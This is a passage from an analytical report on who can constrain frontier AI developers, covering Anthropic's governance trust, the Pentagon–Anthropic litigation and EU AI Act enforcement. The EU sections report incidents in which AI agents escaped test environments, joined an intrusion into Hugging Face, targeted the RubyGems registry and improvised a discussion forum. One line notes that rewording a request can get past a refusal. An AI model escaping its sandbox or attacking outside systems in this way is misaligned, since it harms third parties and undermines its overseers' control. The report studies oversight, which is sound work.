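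The trust's ability to survive a serious quarrel depends on who can amend it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three routes. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or the trustees and directors could do so before the trust gained its board majority. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. The article defends the third route as a failsafe against the trustees, which is reasonable, because no one outside the trust elects them and they could make bad decisions. But the third route could also let investors remove the restraint when they most wanted to, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, stressed.

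Outsiders still can't check what threshold stockholders must meet to override the trust. loops found no clause allowing an override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the share offering, so the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. The company can enforce that agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

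### What Anthropic's share offering changed

Anthropic completed its offering on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The buyers got very little power, because a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. A majority of the co-founders decides how to cast those votes. If there is no majority, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's shares. The Class F share disappears once the co-founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

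The trust's share of board seats has no expiry date, but the founders now have some influence over the seat it needs for a majority. The trust alone chooses three directors and the other stockholders choose three, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news agency report. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders may well control the committee. If they do, they could block a seventh director they disliked, but they could not impose one of their own.

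The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the thezvi blog, concludes from the filing that they can do so together with employees. Employees receive their own Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters, possibly including overruling the trust. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. Even then, he regards the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

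These arrangements should stop impatient investors from forcing cautious management to hurry. They would help much less if management were the problem, because the founders with extra votes include the chief executive, whom the trust might need to restrain.

### November 2023

Directors' strongest legal power over a chief executive is dismissal. OpenAI's nonprofit board used it on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the board was not vetoing a dangerous model, but the case is still the closest precedent for a safety veto that a chief executive refuses to accept.

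OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman, and neither investors nor staff had a vote. But the company's value lay mostly in its researchers, computers and ability to raise more money, and the board could not force anyone to keep providing these. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Many of them also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company staying intact. Some investors considered suing.

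Microsoft made the threat believable. It was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing power, and already had rights to its technology short of AGI. It offered Altman a new laboratory and offered OpenAI's employees jobs there. If they had accepted, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with almost no staff, while the same people did the same research at an ordinary corporation. Even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to let Altman return. The board also weakened its position by explaining so little, since employees had no specific danger to weigh against their loyalty to him.

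OpenAI's present committee would be asking for much less than the earlier board did if it delayed one model, because the chief executive and employees would keep their jobs. That may be why Kolter met no resistance. The directors would also have an explicit agreement that an attorney general could defend in court, which their predecessors lacked. A year-long halt to the flagship model would be harder to sustain, because employees would again lose money, rivals would offer them jobs, and no judge could order them to stay.

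At Anthropic, the trust's directors could end up in the old board's position if they tried to dismiss Amodei. The seven co-founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, and much of the staff might follow them. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, though, the founders and employees could vote to overrule the trust without having to threaten to resign.

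## Contracts and access terms between developers and deployers

The people who decide whether to release a model also decide who may use it and on what terms. Deployers accept those terms by contract, so a developer can bind a hospital or a bank without a regulator. European law puts separate duties on deployers, but a developer can enforce its own terms almost immediately by cutting off a customer's access.

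### How a usage policy works

A usage policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with a model. Developers can help enforce it by checking a customer's identity before opening an account or unlocking a risky feature. They can set rate limits, which cap the number of requests a customer can send in a given time and slow down anyone trying thousands of wordings to get past a refusal. Developers can also use software to detect signs of misuse, and can suspend or close the account of a customer who breaks the rules.

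A lawsuit made public much of how Anthropic's policy for its Claude models works. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree, under the usage policy, not to use Claude for certain applications that it isn't ready for or that Anthropic didn't develop it for.

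If a customer asks Claude to write software for breaking into a company's network, Claude will probably refuse. If the customer rewords the request until Claude complies, Anthropic's safeguards may flag the exchange and block the reply. Anthropic can then warn the customer or restrict or close the account, without first proving in court that the customer broke its terms.

The customer can appeal, but the appeal goes to Anthropic, which wrote the rule and decided that the customer had broken it. The customer could then sue for breach of contract. Software contracts usually cap the damages the seller can owe and give it wide discretion to suspend service, so few such suits would be worth bringing. Someone who uses Claude to draft emails can switch to another chatbot, but a firm that has built its product on Claude could lose days of business to a mistaken suspension.

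Safeguards sometimes block requests they should allow. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version of the model rather than the government one. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon later used the incident against Anthropic in court.

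### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic made Mythos, which is particularly good at finding and repairing security flaws in software, available only to chosen customers. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. To get access, participants had to agree to use Mythos for that purpose. This condition is important because someone who finds a flaw can exploit it as easily as report it.

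Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. According to the California court, it briefed senior officials at several agencies before making the model available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. News reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos by about mid-April, and that the White House budget office was setting up protocols for other agencies to use it. Anthropic also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

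Selective access is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but it lets one company decide whose software gets repaired first. An organisation that Anthropic left out had no obvious legal right to access. The government could override Anthropic's choices, as it did with the export-control order in June.

### Where the developer's power ends

A developer can enforce its terms only if it can see how people use the model and cut them off. When it publishes the weights, it gives up both abilities and has only a licence, which permits use of the model on certain conditions. A licence can forbid weapons work and require anyone who breaks it to delete their copies, but the developer must find out about the breach, identify the person responsible and sue them in a country whose courts will help. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a developer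 may be able to enforce the licence only against people who agreed to it, and not against someone who got a copy from a friend.

Model licences bind the people who were least likely to misuse the model. Large companies will mostly comply because they have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a criminal gang has neither reason to do so.

Anthropic is in a similar position with Claude Gov, the version of Claude it makes for national security agencies. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through Anthropic's partner platforms. Once the model runs on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an officer broke the usage policy, Anthropic would probably never know. The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit".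 Anthropic's main practical sanction would be to stop supplying new models.

A large enough customer can also refuse the terms altogether. The Pentagon did so in the winter of 2025–26, and when Anthropic would not change them, the government did much more than switch suppliers.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon had accepted limits on its use of Claude for about two years. Its version of Anthropic's usage policy was already looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It also allowed weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after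 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

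Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic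 had no objection to that use, and the California court found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to stop it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

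Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

### The designation and its effect on contractors

On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Neither designation stopped Anthropic from selling Claude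 to the public.

The process was poor. Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment while he was also negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. In a memo dated 2 March, he called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

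Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was potentially the most damaging measure, because many large companies do some work for the military. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised it. Under the narrower ban that survives, contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk reported in April. Contractors need not remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

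It is still unclear what counts as Pentagon work. National Law Review asks whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports a defence contract only indirectly. It expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely rather than work out whether the ban applies, which would make the ban's practical effect much broader than its legal scope.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic brought a separate case against each designation on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism. Her ruling left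 the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do this, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could do the same with an update.

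The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the FASCSA case and was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It called the financial harm to Anthropic "relatively contained" and was reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

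On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Huamani reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system.

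The majority relied partly on the CDC refusals and partly on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the CDC was using the commercial model and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

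Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means something subversive or deceptive. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes. National Law Review gives the example of an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The same reasoning could cover most of the tools developers use to enforce usage policies.

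The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because only § 3252 requires an adversary, but they are much harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin's account fits the public posts better, since Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". But the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of its advocacy on AI safety, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account.

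Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, so Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take this one. It had not announced a decision by late November. At the start of December, Lin's permanent injunction blocked the § 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation still kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts, though other federal agencies could use it.

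Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development, which contradicts RedState's account of the uses they allowed. CNBC also reported that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Who should set the limits

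The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues, more practically, that a military that depends on an AI system cannot plan properly if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses. If the software does not carry out an order during a battle, the commander has no time to negotiate with the vendor.

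These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic accepted it could do, and probably for keeping Claude out of systems that other contractors build for the Pentagon. But they don't justify punishing the company in its unrelated business. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

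Punishing a vendor for its terms can also reduce safety. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate, Fortune reported. If that is true, the Pentagon needs developers to warn it when a model is not reliable enough for a task, and Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous killing was partly such a warning. A developer may not give these warnings if it expects to lose other customers for doing so. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had ever raised the same concerns.

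The argument about reliability is stronger than the one about surveillance. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no special authority to decide how much a government may watch its citizens. Congress could settle that question by prohibiting mass surveillance with AI, which a contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude.

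## The European Commission and national authorities

The European Union regulates AI companies through its AI Act of 2024, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model or an AI system on the European market, wherever it is headquartered. The Act exempts systems built only for military or national security use, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

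The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose models and gives the daily work to its AI Office. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the systems that other companies build with those models. *Article 88, EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power over model developers, so a national authority worried about GPT-5 can ask the Commission to act but cannot itself enforce the model rules against OpenAI. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in having a single enforcer, because dividing the work among 27 national regulators has slowed enforcement of Europe's data-protection law.

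Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. Meta had not signed by May 2026, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that have not signed can expect more questions.

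### Asking questions and testing models

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first tool of choice for settling problems is informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Office may use its formal powers when those talks are not sufficient.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer "shall supply" the information, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can also ask the Commission to send a request.

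If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. If Larkfield sold its model in Europe, officials could ask for the version without filters and see how much help it gives with the virus.

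However, they might be testing a model that customers already had. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office can learn of a model before its launch, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch it.

### How a "request" binds a developer

Under *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are enforceable because *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, also lists requests to withdraw or recall a model among the ways to enforce the developer's obligations, according to the text reproduced by Springlex. A developer that refuses to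 withdraw a model therefore risks a fine, but the Commission cannot switch the model off itself.

The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but for a withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article lets the Commission take a model off the market with less evidence than it needs to have the model repaired. But a court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

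A developer can avoid a request by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to European competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case. This process could make a promise from a company's safety framework much more durable, because OpenAI, which can rewrite its own framework, could not change a commitment that the Commission had made binding.

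The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act.

The power to order interim measures is the closest the Commission comes to being able to stop a launch, but it may be vulnerable in court. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the European Parliament and the member states never granted. Article 101 does not list ignoring an interim order as grounds for a fine, although the Commission could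 still fine the developer for the underlying breach. The power also depends on an infringement, so it would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

### Fines and court review

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €400 million can therefore be fined up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €40 billion up to €1.2 billion.

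Larkfield, with revenue of $2 billion, could be fined up to $60 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 applies the full 3% ceiling to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for those failures.

These sums are large enough to influence most companies, but a developer that expected a model to earn much more than 3% of its turnover could decide to pay rather than comply. The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted when setting a fine, which makes prolonged defiance more expensive. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", normally a sum that grows until a company obeys, but only in a passage about setting the amount. It does not expressly empower the Commission to impose one.

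Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Requests for information and some other steps restart this period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk for the developer.

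It is less clear whether a developer can challenge a withdrawal request before the Commission has fined it. Article 101 provides only for review of fines, but the EU's general rules allow companies to challenge acts that have legal effects for them, and a request backed by a possible fine probably does. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend the request. The developer would have to ask the court to suspend it, and keep the model off the market during the case unless the court agreed.

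### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and that month it sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in Europe, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August as the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests, which would explain the difference.

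On 1 September, the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, without naming them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In some requests, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. Others concerned copyright. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, which had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

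In an interview reported on 9 October by Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had answered the earlier requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that formal investigations could follow.

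The companies probably had to answer, although Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU enforcement, a company is usually free not to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a false reply. A request made by decision obliges it to reply. Mondaq explains that the AI Act draws this distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91, which covers models, does not draw it and states that the developer "shall supply" the information. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. A company that ignored its letter because of the title would therefore have a weak case, and Rhein-Zeitung describes the requests as binding.

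The AI Office may find it harder to assess the answers than to get them. The unit in charge had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. With so few staff, though, the Commission will have to neglect some of this work.

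Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, through which it could learn of problems that a developer has not disclosed.

### Models in testing or internal use

Several of the incidents that worried the Commission involved models in testing, which the Act may not cover. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Huxiu legal commentary calls this a structural gap, because the developer's duties depend on placing the model on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in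 the Hugging Face intrusion, according to OpenAI's report.

Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official offered a compromise: the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading would let the Commission respond to the worst cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and a developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The duty to prevent an escape would also start only after the escape. Punto Informatico notes that such a broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and developers.

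Internal deployment raises a different problem, because the company is using the model for real work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, analyses several arguments that the Act covers it. One relies on the Act's reference to a company's "own use in the Union", which would apply to a developer whose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased system. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that deploy AI systems, and companies elsewhere whose systems produce output used in the EU.

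The main objection is that the words about "own use" apply to AI systems, while the Commission's powers in Articles 91 to 93 apply to models. The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal deployment unless this exemption applies, and that the Act does not cover research and testing before internal deployment. The Act would then cover a model that helped a developer's lawyers and recruiters, but it might not cover one that did only AI research, depending on whether research for a commercial laboratory counts as "scientific". Excluding the research model would be a poor result, since Pistillo notes particular concern about models that design and train their own successors.

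The Commission's guidelines count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might meet the first test. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the developer would know much more than the Commission about how essential the model was.

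The Act is clearer about the early life of a model that does reach the market. The Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). Pistillo notes that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that cycle, including during development. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The Commission could therefore hold a developer responsible for careless training after the model goes on sale. On the narrowest reading of the Act, these duties might never apply to a model that its developer cancels before release, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

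### Which incidents developers must report

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and say what they are doing about them. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

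A model's escape from its test environment does not meet this definition unless the escape causes one of those harms. Larkfield's discovery that its model can help make a virus does not meet it either. These are the events a regulator would most want to hear about, because it could still act before anyone got hurt.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, but lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required even that report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether OpenAI had to report it, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

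OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The Commission knew about the incident by then and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

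Companies sometimes tell the Commission more than they have to. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed it on hacking incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But informal briefings depend on companies being willing to share information and knowing what their agents have done. In November, Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were not always aware of what their agents were doing.

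### Deployers and the authorities that supervise them

The EU AI Act regulates deployers mainly according to what they use AI for. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the bank must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use without waiting for an official to tell it to, and inform both the supplier and the national authority.

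Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by more than a year for sensitive uses and by a year for products. Wilson Sonsini and The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the main current dates as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
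| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models; most transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

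Deployers must already tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, and when emotion recognition is being used on them. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Large companies face the higher of the two figures and small ones the lower.

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, enforce most of these rules. Each country chooses its own authorities. Romania's government has proposed its communications regulator as the main authority, with the central bank and the financial and data-protection regulators covering their own fields. Banks would then deal with officials who already understand credit scoring but may know little about how the underlying model works.

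National authorities can issue direct orders, whereas the Commission can mostly only make requests backed by fines. Under *Article 83, EU AI Act*, if a high-risk system lacks its technical documentation, registration or declaration of conformity and the supplier doesn't correct this, the national authority must restrict or prohibit its sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Article 79 gives the authority similar powers over a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, after it has evaluated the system and given the company a chance to correct it. An authority can therefore take a hiring tool off its national market, but the general-purpose model inside the tool would stay available to everyone else.

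The AI Office supervises an AI system if the company that built it, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a recruitment tool that another firm builds on GPT-5 remains under a national authority. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq.

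Penalties and appeals follow national procedure. In some countries a regulator sets the fine, and in others a court does, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The Act requires effective judicial remedies in either case, so a company ordered to give up its hiring tool in Romania would challenge the order in a Romanian court.

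## China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and international bodies

China checks many AI services before the public can use them, whereas European regulators mostly act after a model is on the market. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online speech, runs this system under a short set of rules from 2023. South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require much less of developers, and no international body can give a developer an order.

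### Which services must register in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt, so an unreleased model that writes its developer's code falls outside the rules, however capable it is.

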